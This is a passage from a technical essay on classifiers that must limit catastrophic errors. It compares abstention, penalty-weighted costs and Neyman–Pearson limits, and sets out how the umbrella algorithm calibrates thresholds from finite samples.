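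But counting rules ignores how they relate to each other. A class of 1,000 thresholds has a star number of at most two, so its expected abstention rate after 10,000 examples is at most 0.02%, far below the 7% bound from counting rules.

### Linear classifiers

The closure algorithm failed for halfspaces in the plane when the safe cases lay on a circle. El-Yaniv and Wiener build a similar example in which a learner can never answer on a new case, even with examples of both kinds. Safe cases lie on one arc and unsafe cases on another, and the arcs bulge towards each other like the curves in ")(". They are short enough that a line touching one misses the other. For any unseen point, a line that nearly touches its arc there can separate it from all the examples on that arc, so some rule that fits all the examples gives it the opposite label. The coverage is therefore zero for any number of examples.

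This is a worst case, as the circle was. If the cases come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian (normal) distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with n examples and d measurements, the abstention rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(log n)^(d²) / (n · δ^((d+3)/2)).

The learner doesn't need to know the mixture. The proof counts the corners of two polygons (or their higher-dimensional versions), one around the safe examples and one around the unsafe examples. Only examples at these corners can affect the version space, and Gaussian samples have few such examples.

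El-Yaniv and Wiener take this result as a strong sign that perfect classification could be useful in practice. That seems fair for two measurements, but with ten, the exponent of the logarithm is 100. Even without the constant and the δ term, the bound then exceeds 100% from n = 3 to about n = 10²⁸¹, so it guarantees nothing for any data set that could exist.

The true abstention rate may be far lower. The expected number of corners grows at most like (log n)^(d−1), and Hanneke's counting argument bounds the average abstention rate by a constant times that number divided by n. Later, *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) tightened the high-probability bound by removing one of its two complexity measures, and Hanneke tightened it further by removing a logarithmic factor.

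His version uses the size of the smallest subset of examples that leaves the same version space as the full sample, which the user can compute. If that subset never contained more than 40 examples while the sample grew to 10,000, the abstention rate is at most 13.5% with 95% probability. An even simpler check is to run the classifier on a batch of fresh unlabelled cases and count the abstentions, since whether it abstains doesn't depend on the true label.

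Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so nearly every new case would fall in the disagreement region. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) avoids this by freezing the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers. It considers only final layers whose outputs change at no more than a set rate as those numbers change. If a new case is close enough to labelled ones, only one label is possible for it, and otherwise the classifier abstains. The guarantee depends on the assumption that the true labels also vary this slowly, and it must be recomputed whenever the frozen part changes.

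### What a small error buys

On the two arcs, a learner that insists on zero error must decline every case, but it can answer every case if it tolerates an error rate below 1%. Lines in the plane have VC dimension three, and a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote implies that, with 95% probability, any line that fits 10,000 examples errs on at most 0.66% of cases, whatever the distribution.

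A learner can also compromise between never being wrong and always answering. El-Yaniv and Wiener's "controllable" strategy picks any rule that fits the examples, answers wherever all rules in the version space agree, and uses the chosen rule on a random fraction of the remaining cases. In the example with 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, using the chosen rule on all the remaining cases raises the guaranteed coverage from 93% to 100% and adds at most 0.11% error. Using it on half of them roughly halves both the gain and the error bound.

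Answering a random fraction of the undecided cases ignores that some are riskier than others. Hanneke describes a better method, from work by Chicheng Zhang and Kamalika Chaudhuri, in which the classifier abstains on as few cases as possible while keeping its disagreement with every rule in the version space below a tolerance η. The correct rule is in the version space, so the classifier's error is also below η.

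This trade-off is a bad one in the poisoned-bottle problem. If a million bottles are equally likely to come up and the learner has seen 1,000 safe ones, a classifier that must never be wrong can answer on at most 0.1% of cases. If it is allowed an error rate of just over one in a million, it can answer on all of them, but only by approving the poisoned bottle too.

A limit on overall error restricts false positives more tightly when unsafe cases are common. An overall error of 0.66% means a false-positive rate of at most 1.3% if half the cases are unsafe, but it gives no useful limit if only 1 in 1,000 is. When unsafe cases are rare, a user needs a separate limit on each kind of error. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) sets a limit for each class and then minimizes abstention, which brings the problem close to Neyman–Pearson classification.

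Abstaining doesn't remove the need for data either. For any class of VC dimension d, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution on which no method learning from n examples can reliably keep both its abstention rate and its error below roughly d/(16n). For d = 100 and n = 10,000, that bound is about 0.06%.

### Two related uses of the same test

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh proposed "knows what it knows" learning in 2008. Their learner may say "don't know", after which it sees the answer, but with high probability all its other answers must be accurate. The inputs may come in any order, even one that an adversary picks, so the guarantee is a limit on the total number of abstentions instead of their rate. For a finite class without noise, a learner can meet this standard by answering only where the version space agrees. Each "don't know" brings a label that rules out at least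 one rule, so a learner with a class of N rules abstains at most N − 1 times. For thresholds on a continuous scale, the number of abstentions has no limit, because an adversary can keep choosing cases inside the gap where the threshold could still lie.

In active learning, the learner sees many unlabelled cases and tries to request few labels. CAL, an algorithm by David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner, takes the cases one at a time and requests a label only if classifiers in the version space disagree on the case, so it requests a label exactly when the perfect selective classifier would abstain. For thresholds, the chance of a request after i cases is at most 2/(i + 1), so the algorithm can work out the labels of 10,000 cases from at most about 19 requests on average. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) extends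 this link between active learning and abstention to "pointwise-competitive" classifiers, which match the best available rule wherever they answer, even when no rule is perfect.

The star number also affects how many labels a learner needs when it chooses which cases to label. Hanneke and Yang show that if the star number is finite, the number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If it is infinite, the learner needs at least a constant times 1/ε labels in the worst case, and choosing the cases saves few labels compared with picking them at random.

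## Is a heavy penalty on the catastrophic error as good as a fixed limit?

When the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap, as the two normal curves do, any rule that approves something will sometimes approve an unsafe case. The user can cap the false-positive rate, or assign a penalty to each kind of mistake and let the learner minimize the total penalty. If the user knows the distributions, both approaches lead to the same rules. In practice nobody knows the distributions exactly, and the approaches can give very different results.

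### From prices to a threshold

Cost-sensitive learning gives each false positive a cost, cost(FP), and each false negative another, cost(FN), and for each case the best rule takes the action with the lower expected cost. Suppose a case is safe with probability p. Approving it costs (1 − p) × cost(FP) on average, and rejecting it costs p × cost(FN). Approving is therefore cheaper when

p > cost(FP) / (cost(FP) + cost(FN)).

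Elkan (2001) derives this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. If approving an unsafe case is 99 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the rule approves only cases that are more than 99% likely to be safe. When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which minimizes the total number of errors.

Elkan also allows costs or benefits for correct decisions, but shows that the four numbers still reduce to a single threshold. A well-known data set on German loan applicants sets the cost of lending to a defaulter at 5, the cost of refusing a good customer at 1, and the cost of a correct decision at 0. Elkan objects that these costs are inconsistent, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If we instead count a refusal as 0, a repaid loan as a gain of 1 and a default as a loss of 5, the bank should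 still lend when the probability of repayment is above 5/6. The mistake therefore changes the totals but not the decisions.

### Every limit has a price

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, the best rule under a limit ranks cases by their likelihood ratio. For an exact statement, choose a number k so that the rule "approve when the likelihood ratio exceeds k" has a false-positive rate of exactly α. Then no rule with a false-positive rate of at most α has a higher approval rate. (If many cases have a ratio of exactly k, the rule may have to approve a random fraction of them to reach α.)

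The proof compares this rule with any other rule whose false-positive rate is within the limit. Cases that only the likelihood-ratio rule approves have ratios of at least k, and cases that only the other rule approves have ratios of at most k. Switching to the likelihood-ratio rule therefore changes the approval rate by at least k times the change in the false-positive rate. The false-positive rate can't fall, because the likelihood-ratio rule's rate equals the limit, so the approval rate can't fall either.

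The cost-sensitive rule has the same form. The odds that a case is safe equal its likelihood ratio times the share of safe cases divided by the share of unsafe ones. Elkan's rule approves a case when those odds exceed cost(FP)/cost(FN), which means that its likelihood ratio exceeds

k = (cost(FP) / cost(FN)) × (share of unsafe cases / share of safe cases).

So every limit with a positive k corresponds to some ratio of costs. According to *A layman's note on a class of frequentist hypothesis testing problems* (2015), this cost ratio plays the same role as the multiplier on the limit in the usual Neyman–Pearson approach. The multiplier measures the gain from loosening the limit, since a small increase in the limit raises the approval rate by k times as much. *A Plug-in Approach to Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Tong, 2013) builds classifiers from both forms of the rule, one with a threshold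 on the estimated likelihood ratio and the other with a threshold on the estimated probability.

In the example with two normal curves, a 1% limit puts the threshold at 2.33 and approves 37% of safe cases. The likelihood ratio at that threshold is about 14.2, so if half the cases are unsafe, the limit gives the same threshold as treating a false positive as about 14.2 times as bad as a false negative.

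Now suppose that unsafe cases fall from half of the total to a tenth, and that the user keeps the same price.

| Rule | Share of unsafe cases | Threshold | False-positive rate | Approval rate | Unsafe cases approved per 1,000 decisions | Safe cases approved per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 14.2 | 50% | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 5 | 186 |
| Price of 14.2 | 10% | 1.23 | 11% | 78% | 11 | 702 |
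| Limit of 1% | 10% | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 1 | 335 |

The false-positive rate rises to about 11%, so the rule approves more than twice as many unsafe cases as before, even though they are now five times rarer. To get back to 1%, the user would have to raise the penalty to about 128.

Compared with the 1% limit, the penalty leads to 10 more unsafe approvals and 367 more safe ones per thousand decisions. This is the right response if a false positive really is only 14.2 times as bad as a false negative. But a user who chose 14.2 only because it gave a rate of 1% has lost the guarantee they wanted.

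The drift depends on whether the objective includes the class shares. *Bridging Cost-sensitive and Neyman-Pearson Paradigms for Asymmetric Binary Classification* (Li, Tong and Li, 2020) multiplies each error rate by its cost, and mentions in a footnote that some papers also multiply by the class shares. Without the shares, k is the cost ratio, and the threshold stays at 2.33 whatever the mix. But the weights are then no longer costs per mistake, so a user who knows that a rupture costs ten million dollars can't use that figure directly as a weight.

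A user who does want to set a penalty for each mistake has to track the share of cases that are unsafe. Elkan shows how to correct the probabilities if that share changes and nothing else does. A case that scores 1.23 is about 61% likely to be safe when half the cases are unsafe, but about 93% likely when a tenth are, which is the threshold for a penalty of 14.2. The correction requires the new share, and Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, point out that levels of fraud, for instance, vary continually over time and from place to place. They recommend keeping every classifier that could be optimal under some combination of penalties and class shares, and choosing among them when the system runs.

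### Limits that no price can reach

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's approval rate against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. For a given penalty, points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line with slope k. To minimize the loss, we slide this line up and to the left as far as it can go while still touching the curve.

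A straight line can touch only the curve's concave hull this way, so it can't reach the bottom of a dent. The hull is the shape of a string stretched tight over the curve, from the point where the rule approves nothing to the point where it approves everything.

Suppose a user can choose among three rules. Rule A has a false-positive rate of 1% and approves 30% of safe cases, rule B has 5% and 40%, and rule C has 10% and 80%. Under a 5% limit, B is the best choice. But B has a lower expected loss than A only if the penalty k is below 2.5, and a lower expected loss than C only if k is above 8, so no penalty selects B. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) makes the general point that a threshold inside such a dent in the ROC curve doesn't minimize the expected loss for any penalty.

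The dent also makes B a poor rule. Applying C to a random 4/9 of cases and A to the rest keeps the false-positive rate at 5% but raises the approval rate to 52%. Randomizing can be hard to defend in practice, because two identical cases may get different answers. A user who refuses to randomize needs a limit to get B, since a penalty always leads to A or C.

Thresholds on the true likelihood ratio never produce dents in the ROC curve, because the curve's slope equals the threshold k, which falls as the rule becomes more lenient. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (Medlock and Oppenheim, 2020) proves that thresholds on a score are optimal in the Neyman–Pearson sense exactly when the score's ROC curve is concave. It also gives a procedure that repairs a dented curve without requiring the score's distributions.

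Real scores only approximate the likelihood ratio. If unsafe cases have more spread-out scores than safe ones, the highest scores belong mostly to unsafe cases, and the ROC curve is not concave at its strict end, where few cases are approved. A user worried about catastrophes wants to operate there, but raising the penalty makes the rule jump straight from approving many cases to approving none.

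Neural networks can have the same problem during training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are often the wrong tool for enforcing non-negotiable requirements in deep learning. In one small mathematical example, any penalty weight below 1 has no effect, and any weight above 1 satisfies the requirement by more than needed and gives the worst possible score on the main objective.

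They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They also tried adjusting the weight during training, raising it while the average was below 70% and lowering it while the average was above. This reached 70% for 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried, with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% accuracy for the closest fixed penalty.

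The comparison is slightly biased toward the alternative because, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The requirement also wasn't a limit on false positives, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about Neyman–Pearson classification. They also acknowledge that a model can meet a requirement on its training data and violate it on new data, whichever method they use.

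### Why not just use an enormous price?

If a penalty of 14.2 is too low when conditions change, a user might try a million. With the two normal curves and equal class shares, that puts the threshold at about 7.9, where the rule approves roughly two safe cases in a billion. As the penalty grows without bound, that share falls toward zero. More generally, a rule with a finite penalty rejects everything if no case is likely enough to be safe, which at a penalty of a million means at least 99.9999% likely.

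With a finite sample, an enormous penalty can also have no effect. In the reactor example, the hottest safe run was at 77 degrees and the next unsafe one at 85. A rule that approves everything from 64 to 84 makes no mistakes on these data, and neither does the closure, which stops at 77. Multiplying zero false positives by a million still gives zero, so the penalty does not favor the closure. A flexible model that fits its training data perfectly has the same problem.

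Between these extremes, the right penalty depends on the distributions, which the user doesn't know. Reliable agnostic learning can use a weight of 2/ε on false positives, which is large enough for any distribution, but it bounds the joint probability that an example is negative and classified as positive, not the false-positive rate.

### Finding the price from data

One remedy is to try several penalties and keep the lowest one that meets the limit on held-back data. Li and colleagues tested this in simulations with 1,000 training examples, 30 features and a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. They tried 25 penalties, from about 1 to 99, and measured the false-positive rate on held-back unsafe examples. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of four classification methods and three distributions.

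The selected classifiers nearly always met the limit on the held-back examples, but often exceeded it on the population. In nine of the twelve combinations, at least 19.5% of the classifiers had a true false-positive rate above the 10% limit, and in one combination 82.5% did. The procedure stops at the first penalty that appears to meet the limit, so it tends to select penalties that pass by luck. Li and colleagues also used the umbrella algorithm, which sets its threshold from held-back unsafe examples with a margin for sampling error. With that algorithm, at most 11% of classifiers exceeded the limit, against a target of 10%.

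More careful tuning doesn't solve the problem. *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) notes that a classifier that converges to the best rule under the limit as data grow can't be guaranteed to respect the limit in a finite sample. The best rule's error rate normally equals the limit, so an estimate that converges to it will sometimes exceed the limit. A guarantee requires aiming for an error rate below the limit.

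Li and colleagues found two ways of applying a penalty that can reproduce a given Neyman–Pearson classifier exactly. One uses the penalty only to move the threshold on a probability that the model has already estimated. The other replaces the class shares in that estimate with the penalties on the two kinds of error. Both require the user to build the Neyman–Pearson classifier before working out the matching penalty, so the penalty adds nothing to the guarantee. If the penalty instead changes how the model trains, there is generally no exact match.

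Their own method, TUBE-CS, chooses a penalty without permanently setting any data aside. For each candidate penalty, it repeatedly splits the data to estimate an upper bound on the false-positive rate, and picks the lowest penalty whose bound meets the limit. Li and colleagues compared the three methods on simulated normal data, with a limit of 5% and a tolerance of 10%. The table gives the share of classifiers that exceeded the limit.

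| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Gradient boosting | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price that passes on held-back data | 62.5% | 57.5% | 66.5% | 30% |
| TUBE-CS | 1% | 10.5% | 19.5% | 3% |
| Umbrella algorithm | 6% | 6.5% | 2% | 5.5% |

Only the umbrella algorithm stayed within the tolerance every time. TUBE-CS generally rejected fewer safe cases because it trains on all the data, but its bound is an unproven estimate. Li and colleagues recommend the umbrella algorithm when the limit is strict, and TUBE-CS when the user can relax the limit a little or has too few unsafe examples. Conversely, *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) uses cost-sensitive learning to solve Neyman–Pearson problems with more than two classes.

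### What a limit leaves out

The case for using a penalty goes back to Abraham Wald, who judged rules by their expected loss in his statistical decision theory of the 1940s. From this point of view, a fixed limit on the false-positive rate leaves out how harmful each mistake is.

In Elkan's example of credit card transactions, approving a fraudulent transaction loses the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate transaction costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these numbers, the bank should approve a $100 transaction if it is more than 84.5% likely to be legitimate, but a $10,000 one only if the probability is above 97.8%. A limit on the share of fraudulent transactions that get through counts a $100 fraud and a $10,000 fraud equally.

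A limit also provides no incentive to reduce the rate of catastrophic errors below α. Suppose a better test separates the two curves further, so that safe cases score around 6 instead of 2. Under a 5% limit, the Neyman–Pearson rule still puts its threshold at 1.65 and approves 5% of unsafe cases. Moving the threshold to 3 would approve only 0.13% of them and reject only 0.13% of safe cases. The rule keeps the lower threshold because, within the limit, it aims only to approve more safe cases. With equal class shares, this is equivalent to treating the rejection of a safe case as about 3,400 times as bad as the approval of an unsafe one. For the original curves, the same 5% limit implies that approving an unsafe case is 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, and it would be hard to justify both weightings for the same kind of accident.

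The usual objection to a heavy penalty is that nobody can state the cost of a catastrophe. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, call stating it "difficult or immoral" in some applications. Li and colleagues say the same of a missed cancer, and report that many medical studies use arbitrary costs. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* notes that the cost of the milder error is also hard to state, since it may consist of anxiety and pain.

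Feng and colleagues mention one way to avoid the moral question, which is to ignore the severity of the harm and set the cost ratio to the number of common cases per rare one. If unsafe cases are the rare ones, this always makes k equal to 1. For the original curves, the false-positive rate is then 15.9%, however rare or terrible the accidents are.

A limit is also easier to enforce. Ramirez and colleagues point out that others can check whether a classifier meets a stated limit and can see when the limit is relaxed. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but can pass for routine tuning.

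I find this convincing as an argument for having a limit, but not for relying on a limit alone.

Choosing α still implies a relative penalty for the two kinds of error, as the 3,400 to 1 example shows, even if no one looks at it.

A user who can name even a rough minimum penalty can work out the approval thresholds set by the penalty and by the limit, then use the stricter one. With the sharper test, a 5% limit and a penalty of 14.2, the penalty's threshold is stricter, and the rule approves 0.03% of unsafe cases and 99.5% of safe ones. With the original curves, a 1% limit and a tenth of cases unsafe, the limit's threshold is stricter, and it holds the false-positive rate at 1% instead of the 11% that the penalty alone would allow.

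## How can a limit on the catastrophic error be guaranteed from a finite sample?

A limit on the false-positive rate applies to all future unsafe cases, but a learner can check it only on the unsafe cases in its data. Choosing the most lenient threshold that approves at most 5% of those cases often breaks the limit. Tong and colleagues tried this on 1,000 data sets of 1,000 cases each, drawn from the two normal curves, and only about half of the resulting rules had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the estimate over five parts of the data, did no better.

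The catastrophic error rate in a sample falls above or below the true rate about equally often, so a rule that just meets the limit in the sample has roughly an even chance of exceeding it afterwards. More data makes the violations smaller but barely reduces how often they happen.

The first theory of the subject allowed the true error rate to exceed the limit α. In 2002 Adam Cannon and colleagues let the rate in the sample exceed α by half of a chosen slack, and proved that the true rate would then probably exceed α by no more than the whole slack. With a 5% limit and a slack of 2%, the learner may approve 6% of the unsafe cases in its sample, and the guarantee is that its true rate is probably at most 7%. The slack makes it likely that the best rule under the limit passes the check, which makes it possible to compare the learner's approval rate with that rule's. To guarantee the 5% limit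 itself, the check has to be stricter than 5%.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues' umbrella algorithm answers this exactly.

1. Set aside a random half of the unsafe cases as a calibration sample.
2. Train any scoring method on the other half and all the safe cases.
3. Score the n calibration cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Approve a new case only if its score is above the k-th of these, where k is the smallest rank that keeps the probability of breaking the limit at or below δ.

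That probability comes from a coin-tossing argument. Let q be the score that exactly 5% of all unsafe cases exceed. Nobody knows q, but a rule breaks a 5% limit only if its threshold is below q. The k-th calibration score is below q only if at least k of the n calibration cases score below q, and each case does so with probability 95%, independently of the others. For a general limit α, the probability of a violation is therefore at most

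v(k) = Σ (n choose j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

If the scores have no ties, this is the exact probability. It depends only on n, k and α, so the user can choose k before seeing any scores. With 100 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the possible choices are as follows.

| Threshold | Calibration cases approved | Probability of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 95th score | 5 | 62% |
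| 98th score | 2 | 11.8% |
| 99th score | 1 | 3.7% |
| 100th score | 0 | 0.6% |

The obvious method picks the 95th score. A user with a 5% tolerance has to pick the 99th.

The guarantee holds however the scores were produced, whether by a neural network, a random forest or a random number generator. Useless scores only reduce the number of approvals. However, the calibration cases must be correctly labelled and drawn independently from the same population as the unsafe cases the rule will later be applied to.

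The result depends partly on how the data are randomly split. To reduce this dependence, Tong and colleagues also repeat the split several times and combine the resulting rules by voting. In their simulations, the combined rule stayed within the limit and rejected fewer safe cases on average, but their proof covers only a single split.

### How many unsafe cases it takes

The strictest threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest calibration score. It breaks the limit only if all n calibration cases score below q, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that is above δ, no rank will do. The calibration sample must therefore contain at least

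n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − α)

unsafe cases, rounded up.

| Limit (α) | Minimum with a 5% tolerance | Minimum with a 0.1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 66 |
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 6.9 million |

A 5% limit with a 10% tolerance needs 45 cases, and a 10% limit with a 5% tolerance needs 29. Tong and colleagues mistakenly swap these two figures. Liu and colleagues use 10% for both by default, which needs only 22 cases.

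A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many unsafe cases, whereas cutting the tolerated chance of exceeding the limit from 5% to 0.1% little more than doubles the number. Since the algorithm sets aside only half of the unsafe cases, the user must collect twice the number in the table. That may be feasible for spam, but for reactor conditions that rupture the vessel, it depends on having a simulator or a long record of ruptures.

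The Early Warning Project's 60 observations before a mass killing leave 30 for calibration. With a 5% tolerance, 30 cases cannot support a limit below 9.5%. To help users choose a limit, Tong and colleagues plot an upper bound on the false-positive rate against bounds on the approval rate for every threshold. A random forest was the best of three methods on these data. If political scientists will accept false alarms on at most 40% of the observations with no killing ahead, the plot suggests a limit of about 20% on missed killings, with a 10% tolerance. That would mean up to 12 missed killings in 60 and around 2,500 false alarms.

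I would treat even the 20% with caution. The binomial argument holds only for a rank chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover a user who picks a limit after looking at the plot and thereby uses the calibration scores twice. Records from the same country in successive years are also unlikely to be independent, and Tong and colleagues list the independence assumption as a limitation of their method.

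### A bound on the rate does not bound the number of events

A rule with a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1% approves one unsafe case on average when it is applied to a thousand of them, and about a thousand when it is applied to a million. Both outcomes are consistent with a guarantee that limits the rate to 0.1%.

A user whose real requirement is that no disaster ever happens needs a different calculation. Take the strictest threshold available, the highest of n calibration scores, and suppose the rule then meets m new unsafe cases. It approves at least one of them exactly when the highest of all n + m scores belongs to a new case. Every case is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability is

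m / (n + m).

With 2,995 calibration cases, the minimum for a 0.1% limit, there is a 25% chance of at least one false positive among the next 1,000 unsafe cases. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 calibration cases for every future unsafe case. If unsafe cases arrive every day, there will soon be too many for any calibration sample the system's owner could collect. Reducing the risk further then requires a threshold above every unsafe score seen so far, and without assumptions about the distribution, the user cannot tell from the data how far above is enough.

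### What the guarantee costs in approvals

The margin for sampling error makes the rule reject more safe cases. On the two normal curves, the ideal rule under a 5% limit approves 64% of safe cases. The table shows the umbrella algorithm's median results with a 5% tolerance. These results follow from the distribution of the k-th score.

| Unsafe calibration cases | Of these, approved | False-positive rate | Approval rate |
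|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 250 | 6 | 2.7% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 59% |
| Distributions known | – | 5% | 64% |

A user with only the minimum number of calibration cases gets a false-positive rate far below the limit they set and loses more than a third of the possible approvals. Under a 0.1% limit, the ideal rule approves only 14% of safe cases, and calibrating on the minimum of 2,995 cases cuts that to about 7%.

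In this example the loss shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but Rigollet and Tong prove that this doesn't always happen. Suppose each case has one measurement, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for safe and unsafe cases alike. The learner may take weighted votes between two rules, one that rejects everything and one that approves measurements up to 0.05, but every such vote behaves like one of the two rules. The second rule has a false-positive rate of exactly 5% and approves 5% of safe cases. A learner that aims below 5% to leave a margin must use the first rule and approve nothing, so it loses five percentage points of approvals however much data it has.

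The example is contrived, and the rule that the margin excludes is no better than guessing. But it illustrates a real difficulty: if no available rule has a catastrophic error rate just below the limit, even a tiny margin can greatly increase the other error.

Rigollet and Tong avoid this problem by replacing the count of errors with a convex loss, which rises smoothly as the vote moves towards approval. Tightening the limit slightly then causes only slightly more rejections. They require the average loss on the unsafe cases in the sample to be at most α − κ/√n, where n is the number of unsafe cases and κ depends on δ, the loss and the number of rules that vote. With high probability, the false-positive rate is then at most α, and the loss on safe cases exceeds the best achievable by an amount that shrinks at the rate of one over the square root of the sample sizes.

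The constants in this result are so large that it applies only to very large samples. With two voting rules, the hinge loss (a common convex loss) and 5% for both α and δ, κ is about 11.8, so α − κ/√n is negative until there are about 56,000 unsafe cases. The umbrella algorithm needs 59. Rigollet and Tong's bound has to cover every possible vote at once, because the same data are used to train and check the rule, whereas the umbrella algorithm fixes its score first and then chooses only a threshold. The convex loss also makes the constraint stricter, because it counts an unsafe case that the vote only narrowly rejects as almost a full error.

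*Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015) uses the name Neyman–Pearson oracle inequalities for two requirements. With high probability, the false-positive rate must be at most α, and the gap between the rule's approval rate and the ideal rule's must shrink at a known speed as data accumulate. The umbrella algorithm guarantees only the first, since nobody can prove the second without assumptions about the data.

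Zhao and colleagues prove both for a method that estimates the likelihood ratio directly. They assume that the features are independent within each class and that their distributions are smooth. They also assume a "detection condition", that enough unsafe cases have likelihood ratios just above the ideal threshold. Suppose the ideal threshold is 10 and only 1 unsafe case in 1,000 has a ratio between 10 and 12. Such ratios are 10 to 12 times as common among safe cases, so about 1.1% of safe cases fall in that range. A sample of a few hundred unsafe cases will probably contain none from the range, so the learner can't tell where in the range to set the threshold. Setting it at 12 instead of 10 would reject that 1.1% of safe cases but lower the false-positive rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

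They tested the method on gene-expression data from 246 children with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Of these, 56 were at high risk, and the error to avoid is labelling a high-risk child low-risk. The figures are averages over 1,000 random splits into training and test data.

| Method | High-risk patients labelled low-risk | Low-risk patients labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 5% limit | 3.8% | 76.1% |
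| Naive Bayes | 30.8% | 15.0% |
| Penalized logistic regression | 52.9% | 10.3% |
| Support vector machine | 60.3% | 57.3% |

The standard methods are unusable here, but a test that sends three-quarters of low-risk patients for aggressive treatment is arguably unusable too. An average of 3.8% also does not show that each trained classifier met the limit. Each split trained on 41 high-risk patients, fewer than the 59 that the umbrella algorithm would need for calibration alone.

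### Trading data for assumptions

For rare diseases, there are often too few cases to guarantee a low limit. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, point to a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. If missing a mesothelioma is the catastrophic error, a 5% limit with a 5% tolerance needs almost twice that many mesothelioma cases, and training the classifier needs more.

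One solution is to assume that both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix. The scores of unsafe cases are then also normal, and the ideal threshold for a 5% limit is 1.645 standard deviations above their mean. The learner estimates the mean and standard deviation and allows for the uncertainty in both. This method has no minimum sample size, and it can use every unsafe case in the calibration sample, whereas the umbrella algorithm relies on the few that score highest.

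The guarantee then depends on the shape of the tail, where data are scarcest. Suppose 1 in 100 unsafe cases in the two-curve example is disguised and scores like a safe case. The overall mean and standard deviation barely change, so the fitted normal curve still looks fine. With a 0.1% limit, the fitted threshold lets through about 0.2% of unsafe cases, most of them disguised. With a 5% limit, the discrepancy would be small. The method is therefore most trustworthy for mild limits, which need the fewest cases anyway, and riskiest for the strict limits that make the umbrella algorithm impractical.

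### Limits on more than one error

Some users want limits on several errors. Tong and colleagues sketch an extension of the umbrella algorithm to three classes, such as a dangerous cancer, a milder one and a benign tumour. The rule first compares the estimated probability of the dangerous cancer with one threshold, then that of the milder cancer with another, and calls the tumour benign only if both fall below their thresholds. Each threshold is set using its own calibration sample. As described, this limits how often the rule calls a milder cancer benign, but not how often it calls a milder cancer dangerous. Ye Tian and Yang Feng's multiclass version, published in 2025, limits the errors of several classes at once.

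Several limits may be impossible to meet together. On the two normal curves, the threshold that treats both classes alike makes 15.9% errors in each, so no threshold can bring both rates down to 10%. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, allow the rule to leave some cases undecided. They then limit two selective error rates:

- the selective false-positive rate, which is the share of unsafe cases labelled safe among the unsafe cases that get an answer;
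- the selective false-negative rate, which is the share of safe cases labelled unsafe among the safe cases that get an answer.

The aim is to leave as few cases undecided as possible while keeping both rates within their limits. Excluding undecided cases from the denominator prevents a rule from looking accurate just by rarely deciding. It also makes the first limit stricter than the usual one, which counts all unsafe cases. If a rule decides 80% of unsafe cases and labels 10% of those safe, it labels only 8% of all unsafe cases safe.

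The best rule uses two thresholds on the likelihood ratio. It approves cases above the higher one, rejects cases below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided. For the two normal curves and a 10% limit on each error, the thresholds correspond to scores of about 1.4 and 0.6, and 19.4% of cases fall between them if the classes are equally common.

#### Calibrating two thresholds

With real data the learner has to choose both thresholds from a calibration sample, and there may be thousands of possible pairs. Some will look good by luck. Rava and Gang test each pair separately in each class. If the rule makes e errors and k correct decisions on the calibration cases of one class, the test statistic is

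B(e, k) = (1/α) ∫ (r/α)ᵉ ((1 − r)/(1 − α))ᵏ dr, with r running from 0 to α.

The integrand is the likelihood of these counts if the true error rate is r, divided by their likelihood if it is α. B averages this ratio over all rates below the limit, so B rises with every correct decision and falls with every error. Under a 10% limit, 50 correct decisions and no errors give a B of about 38. A pair passes if B exceeds a critical value c in both classes.

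B behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets, at fair odds, that the error rate is below α. If the rate is exactly α, the gambler's expected gain on each bet is zero, whatever has happened so far, so B is a martingale. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 then implies that the probability of B ever exceeding c is at most 1/c.

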